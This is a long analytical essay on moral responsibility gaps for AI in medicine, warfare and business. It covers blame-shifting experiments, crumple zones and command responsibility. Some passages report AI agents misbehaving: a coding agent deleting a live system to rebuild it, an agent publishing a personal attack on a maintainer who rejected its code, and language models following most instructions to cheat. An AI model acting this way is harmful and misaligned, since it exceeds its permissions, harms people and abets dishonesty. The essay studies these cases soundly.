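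These arguments create a dilemma for anyone who believes in responsibility gaps. Suppose an AI tool leads to an unnecessary operation. Either someone was careless in building, buying or using the tool and deserves blame, or everyone took proper care. In the second case, the harm resembles a rare reaction to a well-tested drug. It is a misfortune for which the patient should receive compensation, but it is hard to see why anyone must be guilty of it.

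A possible answer comes from Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that a gap exists if something with at least a minimal capacity to act does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A drug does not act, so its side effects leave no gap, whereas Sparrow's aircraft does act. The comparison with a human is less helpful for a diagnostic tool. A pathologist who misreads a slide deserves blame if she was careless or drunk, but the tool was neither. She would not deserve blame if she had made the same mistake after taking every care, so the blame she would deserve for carelessness does not show that anyone deserves blame for the tool's mistake.

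*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's argument presupposes something incoherent, a machine that makes genuine decisions yet is not responsible for them. Sparrow can point to child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too young to understand the moral significance of what they do, so punishing them would be wrong. He infers that when a child army kills civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. The example shows that something can decide without being blameworthy, but it counts against the rest of his argument. Most people would blame the adults who armed the children, and would blame them more for knowing that they could not control what the children did.

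The better examples of responsibility gaps involve groups. In March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the ferry company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual seriously enough at fault. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses this case to argue that the blame individuals deserve can add up to less than the disaster seems to warrant.

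Voting can have a similar effect. Da Silva describes a puzzle in which a committee makes a decision that every member opposes. Suppose three people must decide whether a hospital should adopt an AI tool, and they have agreed to adopt it only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

| Member | Is it accurate enough? | Will staff have time to check it? | Does it suit our patients? | Would this member adopt it? |
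|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The hospital adopts it |

If the tool harms a patient, each member can truthfully say that she thought the hospital should not have it. This only partly excuses them, because they agreed to a procedure that could approve a tool they all opposed, and any of them could have objected when it did. But each deserves less blame than a director who bought the tool on her own authority while believing it unsafe.

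No AI took part in the vote or the sinking, which supports the view that responsibility gaps are not new. Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2025 that the AI responsibility gap is inevitable and unproblematic as well as not new. Gogoshin also thinks that AI neither creates a new problem nor makes an old one worse, but her reason is more radical. She thinks the practice of blaming people is itself flawed and often harmful, and that what matters is reducing harm and improving how people make moral decisions. She concludes that we should worry less about how opaque AI is and more about the people behind it and what they want. One can take that advice without giving up blame, and professions probably cannot give it up. A medical board may take away a careless doctor's licence only to protect patients, but the doctor and her colleagues will understand it as a judgement on her.

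Danaher goes further and argues that a gap can be desirable. Some choices are tragic because every option seriously wrongs someone. If two patients need the last ventilator, a doctor who chooses between them may suffer for years whatever she decides. Danaher suggests that it is sometimes better to leave such a choice to a machine, which will not suffer, even if nobody is then responsible for the result. Jake, the drone operator who had to decide which of two men to kill, might have welcomed this. Delegation spares the doctor, but somebody still has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient, the sicker one or the one who arrived first, and the hospital should have to defend that rule to both families.

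### An impossibility theorem

Most of this debate relies on intuitions about cases. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to settle part of it with mathematics. They model groups of humans and AI agents that influence one another, and ask whether the responsibility for a harm can be divided among the members in a way that meets four requirements:

- a member gets a share only if his or her actions affected the probability of the harm;
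- no member's share is greater than the probability of the harm that he or she could foresee;
- at least one share is large enough to matter;
- the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups with a feedback loop that includes both humans and AI. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, a diagnostic AI passes its findings to a treatment AI, which advises a physician. The physician's updates then go back to the diagnostic AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the proportion of its actions that its human supervisor would not approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

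Let *L* be the lowest autonomy of any AI in the loop and *n* the number of members. The crucial step is a lemma which holds that, for a harm that arises from the loop itself, no member can foresee it with a probability above 1 − *L*, because everyone's predictions depend on what an autonomous AI will do. The rest is arithmetic. If no share can exceed 1 − *L*, the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*). They have to add up to 1, which is impossible if

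*L* > 1 − 1/*n*

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this limit the accountability horizon. It is about 0.667 for a loop of three. The table gives their figures for such loops.

| Lowest autonomy in the loop | Largest share for one member | Largest total for three | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (the hospital) | 0.825 | 2.475 | None |
| 0.621 (a group of financial traders and AI agents) | 0.379 | 1.137 | None |
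| 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.399 | 0.601 |

The paper concludes that, above the horizon, audits and oversight boards cannot help unless they also make the AI less autonomous. The theorem does not apply without a loop, however autonomous the AI is. Tests of the formula on 3,000 randomly generated groups show that the model is internally consistent, but the paper does not measure the autonomy of any real system.

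Professional work contains such loops, as when an engineer revises a design after the software's proposal and the software responds to her revision. The model also assumes that each loop settles into a stable state, which seems reasonable for a design office but doubtful for a battle in which the enemy is trying to disrupt it. But the requirements are a bigger problem than the loops.

If nobody's share of responsibility can exceed the probability of harm they could foresee, responsibility gaps can arise without AI. Suppose a surgeon operates while drunk, knowing that this gives her patient a 10% chance of dying, and he dies. If nobody else contributed, her share is at most 0.1, so at least nine tenths of the responsibility belongs to no one. Most harms in medicine and engineering are improbable in advance. If each of three members of a loop could foresee a 2% chance of a harm, their shares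 would add up to at most 0.06, even if the AI had no autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a fair division exists below the horizon avoids this only by assuming that the foreseeable probabilities add up to at least 1.

The lemma has the opposite weakness when harm is likely. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from a limit on how much information a member has about the outcome, but someone can know little about what an AI will do and still be nearly certain of the result. A physician who has no idea which of five drugs a treatment AI will pick can still foresee the harm if she knows her patient is allergic to all five.

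Even if the theorem were sound, a group below the horizon might have no one who could answer to the patient, because the model assigns shares of responsibility to AI agents as well as to people. In the hospital example, the physician can bear at most 0.825 of the responsibility, so at least 0.175 must go to software.

The theorem may be most useful as a reason not to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide up. If two officers jointly order a massacre, neither is only half to blame. The law can likewise hold each of several wrongdoers liable for all of a harm they caused together. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if a group's joint contribution is enough to ground responsibility.

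### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a person could volunteer to be responsible for what a machine does. They accept much of Sparrow's argument, including that blaming the machine is pointless and blaming an unwilling officer is unfair, but they deny that a person must have controlled or caused an action to be responsible for it. A sufficiently senior commander or politician could sign a "blank check", agreeing in advance to take the blame and the praise for whatever autonomous weapons do. The prestige of high office would be the reward for accepting this risk. They argue that the army should not use the weapons if nobody is willing to sign.

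Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal works like scapegoating, in that people create the link between the person and the deed instead of discovering it, but they believe informed consent makes it fair. Consent does make it fairer to impose a penalty on someone, but it probably cannot make that person guilty. A mother who offers to go to prison for her son's robbery may be sincere and well informed, but a court would still be wrong to convict her of it.

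Da Silva reports a dilemma that Maximilian Kiener raises for proposals of this kind. If the commander did nothing blameworthy, her office cannot make her blameworthy, and if she did something blameworthy, there was never a gap for her to fill. Kiener and David Enoch both think that people can still take responsibility afterwards by accepting duties such as apologising and making amends, though Enoch denies that anyone can choose to be blameworthy.

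Signing the cheque still matters, because the commander can no longer say that she thought the weapon was reliable. If she agrees that an unpredictable weapon might attack anyone and then sends it into a town, she deserves blame for taking that risk, whether or not the weapon kills a civilian. Her signature is evidence that she knew the risk, but it doesn't make her any more to blame for taking it.

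Under a stricter version of the idea, known as the "moral gambit", everyone who knowingly designs, builds or deploys an autonomous weapon would personally accept responsibility for its unforeseen effects. They must do so freely and as individuals, not merely because of their rank, and the army must help them understand the weapon and audit its use. The proposal permits such gambits only for weapons intended not to kill, because with lethal weapons they would be gambling with other people's lives.

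Armies may not enforce this arrangement. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and announced that December that it would punish nobody. Human beings had chosen the target, so no learning machine complicated the inquiry. An officer who expects similar leniency risks little by accepting responsibility in advance. Where an army does enforce the arrangement, officers may become as defensive as doctors who fear lawsuits, because they would be held responsible for harm the weapon caused but seldom for harm it could have prevented.

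Trystan Goetze's notion of moral entanglement is a form of vicarious responsibility, meaning responsibility for what another person or thing did, and it does not depend on a prior agreement. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, a good parent apologises and pays for the glass even if she could not have prevented it. Engineers whose system injures someone may be responsible for the injury in a similar way, and an engineer who said only that she had followed the specification would seem to have missed something. Moral entanglement resembles the agent-regret of the blameless lorry driver. It explains why the engineers should face the victim and help to put things right, but it does not give the victim grounds for blaming them.

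Another way to fill a responsibility gap is to hold a group responsible. Seumas Miller analyses collective responsibility as joint responsibility, in which people who act together towards a shared goal are each responsible, with the others, for the result. This can justify blame because it traces the harm to what individuals did and intended. It suits a targeting team better than the makers of an AI model, who may number in the thousands and share no goal more specific than a working product. Pettit would instead hold the organisation itself responsible. A company can pay compensation, change its procedures and admit fault, but as Da Silva observes, it cannot feel pain, so these measures may not satisfy victims who want retribution.

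The simplest remedy is strict liability, which makes someone pay for a harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Christian List, Pettit's co-author on group agents, suggests it as a second-best solution where the AI itself cannot be responsible. Suppose a diagnostic tool seriously injures one patient in 10,000 and each injury costs $500,000. If the manufacturer must pay for every injury, it can add $50 to the price of each use and compensate every victim without a trial about who was careless. It also has a reason to improve the tool, because a change that costs $20 per use and halves the injuries would save it $25 per use in compensation.

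Strict liability works well for covering the patient's medical bills and lost earnings, but it does not try to identify anyone who deserves blame. A manufacturer that accepted these terms in advance agreed to pay for the harm whether or not it was at fault. If its engineers did nothing wrong, it would be unfair for a patient who received $500,000 to then blame them for the injury.

### What a professional role adds

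Professions decide in advance who must answer if something goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens compare their blank check to the role of a ship's captain, who answers for the crew as part of the job. The comparison understates the captain's role, which also includes duties, such as training the crew and posting a lookout, and the powers to carry them out.

Suppose a hospital puts one doctor in charge of an AI tool that rates thyroid nodules. She can compare its ratings with biopsy results every month and withdraw the tool if they diverge. After an upgrade to the ultrasound scanners, the tool begins to rate harmless cysts as cancers, an error that no reasonable test would have predicted. The first patient to lose half his thyroid may have nobody to blame. But if the doctor skips her monthly comparisons and another fifty patients have the same operation, she cannot claim that the error was unforeseeable,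 because it was her job to check for it and she should have known by then.

Her role closed the responsibility gap for those fifty patients, because it made the harm to them a case of ordinary negligence rather than a mysterious failure of the machine. It could not do this for the first patient, but it does give him someone who must find out what happened, explain it to him, warn others and see that he is compensated. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, the role can close the gaps in public accountability and active responsibility while leaving a gap in culpability. If everyone took proper care, that remaining gap is no injustice to him, although he was seriously harmed and may find it hard to accept that nobody is to blame.

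A successor who took over the job a week after his operation would be in much the same position. She could explain the error and repair what can be repaired. She could also apologise on the hospital's behalf, but not as the person who made the mistake.

This depends on whether the role gives its holder a real chance to prevent harm. If the hospital had denied the doctor the biopsy results or the authority to switch off the tool, she would have been like the airline agent who could only read the screen to a stranded passenger. The managers who withheld them would deserve more of the blame.

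## Passing the blame to a machine, and having it passed back

Managers who kept biopsy results from the doctor in charge of an AI tool might say afterwards that the tool had misled everyone. That would be moral buck-passing, in which someone who is responsible shifts the blame, or the feeling of responsibility, to another person or a machine. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. An injured patient may find it hard to tell the two apart, because in both cases nobody admits fault.

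Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot for giving a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about bereavement fares. Moffatt had relied on the advice, and the airline refused to honour it. According to *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity for which the airline was not responsible. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812. There was no responsibility gap, because the airline had put the chatbot on its website and could have checked its answers.

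Engineers can make a subtler excuse out of a system's error rate. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) describes a tumour detector that is right 94% of the time. As long as its mistakes stay within the promised error rate, the engineers can answer every complaint by saying that it performed as expected. But somebody chose to accept that error rate, as the designers of Matthias's lung-cancer system did, and can explain why. The paper adds that people sometimes blame a computer sincerely, because victims who cannot tell which of many people was at fault may blame the system instead.

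Experiments on shifting responsibility measure whether people who hand over a decision feel less responsible for it, whether they behave worse, and whether others blame them less. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a doctor who signs an AI's recommendation might feel untroubled by a bad result and still lose the lawsuit.

### Delegation between people

The basic experiment, reported in Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), involved only people. One player could divide a sum of money fairly, divide it unfairly or let another player decide. The players who did badly out of an unfair division could then punish the others. They punished the first player less for an unfair division if the other player had chosen it, which they would not have done if they had cared only about the money. The prospect of shifting blame was a strong motive for delegating. A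 simple measure of each player's responsibility predicted punishment better than theories based on a dislike of inequality or a wish to repay unkindness.

The first player may have deserved less blame, rather than just passing it on, if the second player was free to divide the money fairly and chose not to. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, tested this by giving the second player only unfair options. Delegating therefore guaranteed an unfair result, yet players who delegated still received less punishment than those who chose an unfair division themselves.

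An intermediary who could only choose between two unfair divisions received more punishment than one who stood by while the first player chose. Intermediaries who only started a random draw did not receive this extra punishment. So people can attract blame by making a choice, even one that could not have prevented the unfairness. A doctor who picks between two bad options on an AI's list could be blamed in the same way.

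Trying to shift blame can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced an unfair decision. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on behaviour, the largest set on delegation to AI. In most of them, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

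In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Number of participants | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | Every report matched the roll | 152 | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | Every rule gave the true number | 142 | About 75% |
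| They chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | They chose the accurate examples | 150 | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | They chose maximum accuracy | 153 | About 15% |

A second study let people decide whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to say they want it. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program and doesn't have to write a lie in advance, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6".

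The figure for the dial may exaggerate the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have appeared honest only 14% of the time. But the choices were not random. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated as much as they could. Random choice among the six dishonest settings would have led only a sixth of them to do so.

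When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from a human as from an AI, so these results do not show that people treat machines as better scapegoats than other people. In a further experiment on tax, participants intended human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and AI agents 82.9%. Humans and AI differed more in how often they complied. Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-rolling one. All four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

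The chance that a subordinate will refuse is a safeguard that professions take for granted. If 100 managers each asked a human assistant to falsify a safety report, and the assistants behaved like the people in these experiments, perhaps 60 or more would refuse. Assistants that always complied would produce 100 false reports, even though the managers were no more dishonest.

Other experiments suggest that sharing a decision matters more than whether the partner is a person. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, used a dictator game, in which one side divides money and the other must accept the split. People who decided alone made few selfish choices. They made more when they shared the decision with a computer, about as many as when they shared it with another person. The type of partner also had no effect on how responsible or guilty they felt. A 2017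 draft by Strobel and Kirchkamp had reported a strong effect on felt responsibility, so anyone who cites the draft will contradict the published result.

People can also share responsibility less directly, by contributing to an algorithm's training data. In Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), people's choices trained an algorithm that made moral decisions. When more people contributed data, so that each had less influence on the algorithm, they chose selfishly more often. A doctor who is one of thousands whose notes train a hospital's AI may feel similarly unimportant.

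Conscientious people may be especially tempted to pass the blame to a machine. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the recipient less. Those who cared about others were more likely to involve it than those who mainly cared about themselves, perhaps because openly keeping the money would have made them feel worse. People who considered the AI more responsible also used it more. They may have used it for that reason, or come to believe it afterwards to justify using it.

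### Feeling less responsible

In the 2000s Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued that a computer interface can create a "moral buffer" between people and the effects of their decisions, and that this might weaken their sense of responsibility. An officer who plans a missile strike by clicking on icons does not see the people it will kill. If the software also recommends the target, the officer may begin to think of the strike as the software's decision.

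A moral buffer is different from automation bias. A doctor may check an AI's output thoroughly and still feel that the AI made the decision, or accept it without checking and feel entirely responsible. Training doctors to catch more errors might therefore not reduce the moral buffer.

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prevel and colleagues tested something close to Cummings's idea on 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack an enemy on a simulated radar display. If they held fire, the enemy would kill five allied soldiers, but attacking might kill other allies nearby. Sometimes they had only basic visual help, sometimes a scale that showed the risk to allies, and sometimes a recommendation.

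The software recommended whichever choice had the lower expected losses. If ten allies each faced a 30% risk from an attack, the expected loss was three (10 × 0.3), less than the five expected from holding fire, so it recommended attacking. If 20 allies each faced a 40% risk, the expected loss was eight, so it recommended holding fire.

After each round, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, so they still felt responsible, but less so with more help. How often they attacked did not differ significantly with the level of help. In the difficult cases, they attacked about 54% of the time overall.

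Salatino and colleagues also measured the cadets' sense of agency less directly. People tend to perceive a shorter delay between an action and its result when the action is voluntary, so the cadets estimated the delay between a key press and a tone. Their estimates did not depend significantly on how much help they had. Perhaps the software changed what the cadets thought about their responsibility without changing their basic sense of having acted, but 31 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

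*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes a later experiment that compared an aggressive AI with a cautious one. The advice influenced cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one, although following the cautious AI might have improved their behaviour.

The cadets were not obviously wrong to feel less responsible. Nobody had told them how the software produced its recommendations, so a cadet who followed one could truthfully say that part of the reasoning was not hers. But the final choice was always hers, and she could have estimated the losses herself. An officer on a real mission who had the same information and time but left the reasoning to the software would have to answer for doing so, and could not use it as an excuse.

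### Whether other people accept the excuse

In 2017, after a rival airline went bankrupt, Lufthansa blamed its booking software for a jump in fares. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether that is true in *Hiding Behind Machines*.

Their 149 participants each solved ten puzzles, then chose whether to let their own answers determine a stranger's bonus or to delegate. Some could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the participants did. The stranger could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 points, worth €4, depending on the decision and its outcome. The table shows the average changes in pay.

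| Possible delegate | Result | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Failure | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.97 |
| Machine | Failure | +8.53 | +12.96 | 4.43 |
| Human | Success | +20.28 | +20.94 | 0.66 |
| Machine | Success | +23.78 | +27.00 | 3.22 |

Only the difference of 4.43 points was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person. The evidence for this is weak. They report no direct test of whether 4.43 is significantly larger than 0.97. People who delegated to the machine also earned 3.22 points more when it succeeded, so perhaps the strangers simply approved of using the machine. Participants did not try to exploit any advantage either. The machine was chosen by 56% of those who could delegate to it, and a person by 46% of those who could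 delegate to one, which is not a significant difference.

More recent experiments suggest that blaming a machine does little to deflect blame. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could punish others who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. They considered someone who followed an AI's selfish advice more responsible than someone who followed a human's, but they punished the two about equally. A researcher who surveyed people only about responsibility might therefore wrongly expect a difference in punishment.

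The strongest evidence against the excuse comes from Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who handled loan applications with either an AI or another human. The work led to a harm, such as discrimination against applicants, and the story didn't show which of the two had caused it. People consistently held the employee who worked with an AI more responsible, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale.

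People held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI, even when they imagined being the employee themselves. In the fourth study, they rated their own responsibility at 55.6 with an AI partner and 45.3 with a human one. Those who judged someone else gave higher ratings, 64.1 with an AI partner and 55.1 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect of the AI partner to perceived autonomy. On their account, people saw the AI as software that works within limits set by others, so they assumed that any discretion lay with the human.

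That reasoning is partly right, because an AI cannot deserve blame. But it does not follow that the employee deserves the AI's share. She did exactly what the employee with a human partner did, and the people who chose the AI might deserve more of the blame than she does. The researchers did not register their plans in advance. The studies also used imagined situations, so a real employee facing dismissal might be less willing to accept responsibility.

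The results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish handing a task over from working on it with a machine. In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, the person who delegated took no further part, while the bank employee was present throughout. A doctor who reviews an AI's output is more like the bank employee.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person closest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers.

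One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and in bad weather. One of them pulled the nose up and mostly kept it there, so the wings lost lift. At times the stall warning stopped because the measured speed was too low for the computer to accept. When he correctly lowered the nose, the warning sounded again. The two pilots' control sticks were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. Less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea.

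The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that automation had helped to create the conditions for them. It did most of the flying that would have kept the pilots in practice, and left them in control just when flying was hardest. Describing this as pilot error was easy, but it leaves out the people outside the cockpit who designed the warnings or decided how much manual flying pilots should practise.

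The pilots could have been a moral crumple zone even if they deserved some blame. Other crews had recovered from similar failures of the airspeed readings, so these pilots had some control and perhaps did deserve some. They were a crumple zone to the extent that they received more blame than they deserved. To estimate how much more, one has to ask what a competent pilot with the same training and the same misleading signals would have done.

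Medsker and Virmani apply the idea to a failure at Amazon in December 2025. Kiro, an AI coding agent, was supposed to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their cloud computing costs. Instead, Kiro deleted the live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that the engineer had no way to interrupt the deletion.

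They go too far when they say that no human could have prevented the failure. By their own account, Amazon required two people to approve such changes when engineers made them, but had not extended the rule to AI agents. Someone could have extended it or narrowed the permissions. The engineer deserved some blame if she had set those permissions carelessly, but whoever let an AI agent bypass a safeguard designed for humans probably deserved more.

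Blaming the engineer can also protect other people. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) observes that punishing frontline workers can hide the fact that people and institutions further up are often equally or more deserving of punishment. A manager might tell customers who complain that the AI made the decision, and tell the board that the engineer approved it, without mentioning their own decision to buy the system.

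### What AI practitioners say

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 with technical backgrounds, seven with legal backgrounds and seven with sociotechnical backgrounds. Several described excuses that developers could use. One machine-learning engineer recalled Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined an AI developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component." Another engineer said a programmer can trace an ordinary software fault to a particular line, but that it is hard to point to anyone when a probabilistic model goes wrong. A researcher wondered whether developers remain accountable for a model that has kept learning for six months after they set it up.

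A professor of computer science had a good answer to such excuses. If a dog bites someone, the victim sues the owner, not the dog. The owner can be held liable without having foreseen that particular bite, and can't escape liability by saying that nobody knows what a dog is thinking.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe "nominal responsibility", in which someone is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene. This is likely to create a moral crumple zone. It came up in three interview passages, compared with 13 about people deflecting blame. Those counts do not measure how common either is, because the interviews were designed for a broader project, and developers may notice excuses more readily than they notice the people harmed by them.

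The paper's main claim is the stronger one that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries, unless the arrangement itself changes. One example involves OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. Early in 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted code to a popular software library. A volunteer maintainer rejected it, and the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

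Nobody could hold the operator to account during that week, but there was no responsibility gap, because someone had set the agent running and left it to publish under a false identity. That person was open to blame whether or not the volunteer knew whom to ask. Requiring operators to register their agents might have solved the problem within a day. Nguyen and colleagues accept that some of the conditions they describe have remedies of this kind, such as giving a named person clear responsibility. Their argument is most convincing about the AI itself. One manager said "we cannot put an algorithm to jail", and an AI cannot answer for its actions in any other way either.

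### Professionals under a code

Few of the people in these experiments belonged to a profession. They played for small sums and had no obligations to the strangers affected by their choices. Participants in the die-rolling experiment could gain 25 cents by cheating and did not risk losing a professional licence. The results show that delegation can change how people behave, feel and judge each other, but we cannot infer from them how large those effects would be in a hospital or an army.

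Professionals have more to lose, which could give them a stronger reason to look for an excuse, though it could also make them less likely to shift blame to an AI. Doctors order more tests when patients can sue, partly to protect themselves, and an AI's recommendation in the patient's record could serve the same purpose. Filler warns that armies could use AI as a "moral car wash".

A professional code makes some excuses harder to use. In the loan experiments, nobody had said in advance who would answer for a mistake, whereas hospitals and regiments normally settle this beforehand. A patient's doctor cannot plausibly claim that she was just one member of a team that included some software. But her clear role also makes her easy to blame when the real fault lies with whoever bought the software. Studies in which mock jurors judge radiologists are a better guide than the loan experiments to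 how people treat a professional with a recognised duty.

The Belgian cadets, the closest participants here to trained professionals, had studied the law of war and still felt less responsible when software helped them. Since Salatino and colleagues did not test civilians, we cannot tell whether training reduced the effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares cadets with civilians, but it measured how they used advice rather than how responsible they felt. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing. This suggests that training can teach people when to rely on a machine, but a cadet who relies on it for good reasons might still blame it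 afterwards.

A professional code also has to reach the people who do the work. The interviews by Nguyen and colleagues contained 20 passages about practitioners who did not know the relevant standards or had no contact with them. The academic papers that the team reviewed had not mentioned this problem. Few software developers have a licensing board that requires them to learn a professional code.

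The experiments by Köbis and colleagues have the clearest practical lesson, because institutions control how their members instruct machines. A hospital manager who tells a scheduling system to "maximise throughput" can later deny wanting it to delay the sickest patients. If the manager has to write down which patients may wait and for how long, that denial is much less believable. About a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules in the experiments still cheated, but in a hospital such rules would leave a record of what the manager had asked for.

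The person who reviews the machine's output needs a different kind of protection. Medsker and Virmani list three things reviewers need: information about why the system proposes an action and whether that action is reversible, enough time to consider it, and the ability to refuse it, built into the system rather than just written in a policy. If a doctor has all three and signs without looking, the hospital can fairly blame her.

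## Command responsibility: what a commander answers for

Command responsibility is a commander's duty to answer for what forces under his or her authority do. An army assigns this duty before anyone makes a mistake. Lawyers use the term for a doctrine of criminal law, but sailors have a much older custom that a captain answers for whatever happens to the ship.

### The general and the sleeping captain

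Command responsibility can make a commander guilty of crimes he did not order. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must show that he had effective control of the forces, that he knew or should have known about their crimes, and that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have the culprits punished.

The most famous conviction, that of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, predates this wording. His troops killed many thousands of civilians in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War. An American military commission sentenced him to death, although he said that his communications had collapsed and that he had known nothing of the killings. Two Supreme Court justices objected that nobody had charged him with knowing about them. Later courts have required more to convict. In 2018 appeal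 judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One of their reasons was that the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for him to investigate from another country.

Naval custom makes no such allowance. Filler cites US Navy Regulations, which make a captain responsible for the ship even while away from the bridge. His example of a sleeping captain has a real counterpart. At about 1:30 a.m. on 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain, Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin, which the impact crushed. The officer on watch had not woken him, although his standing orders required it. The Navy removed him from command, brought criminal charges, dropped them and then censured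 him by letter.

The Navy held Benson accountable for the collision although he took no part in the manoeuvres that led to it. Navies have never required a captain to judge each act of the crew personally, so the custom of holding captains accountable counts against the strict reading of the judgment condition. It fits the looser reading better, because a captain decides how to train the crew, who stands watch and when the watch must wake her. In Filler's view, navies remove captains who "fail to build organizations capable of acting responsibly without constant supervision".

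But the custom is a poor guide to blame. Benson had been captain for only five weeks, although he had been the ship's second-in-command before that. An absolute rule would have cost him his post even if he had done everything possible in those weeks. A navy can defend that severity because the rule makes clear to everyone aboard who is in charge and gives the captain every reason to prepare the crew, but it would be unjust for a court to imprison him on the same basis.

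### A weapon cannot commit a crime

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* describes autonomous weapons as acting increasingly like subordinates in a military hierarchy. The doctrine of command responsibility does not cover them, because it applies to crimes that subordinates commit, and software cannot form the intent that a war crime requires. The law therefore treats the commander as the person who carried out the attack.

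A commander can be criminally responsible for his soldiers' crimes if he should have known about them, but the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge for his own attacks. A commander who carelessly deploys a machine that shoots prisoners may therefore not be guilty of a war crime, even though he could be guilty if he carelessly overlooked his soldiers' plan to shoot them. His own army could still court-martial him for neglecting his duty.

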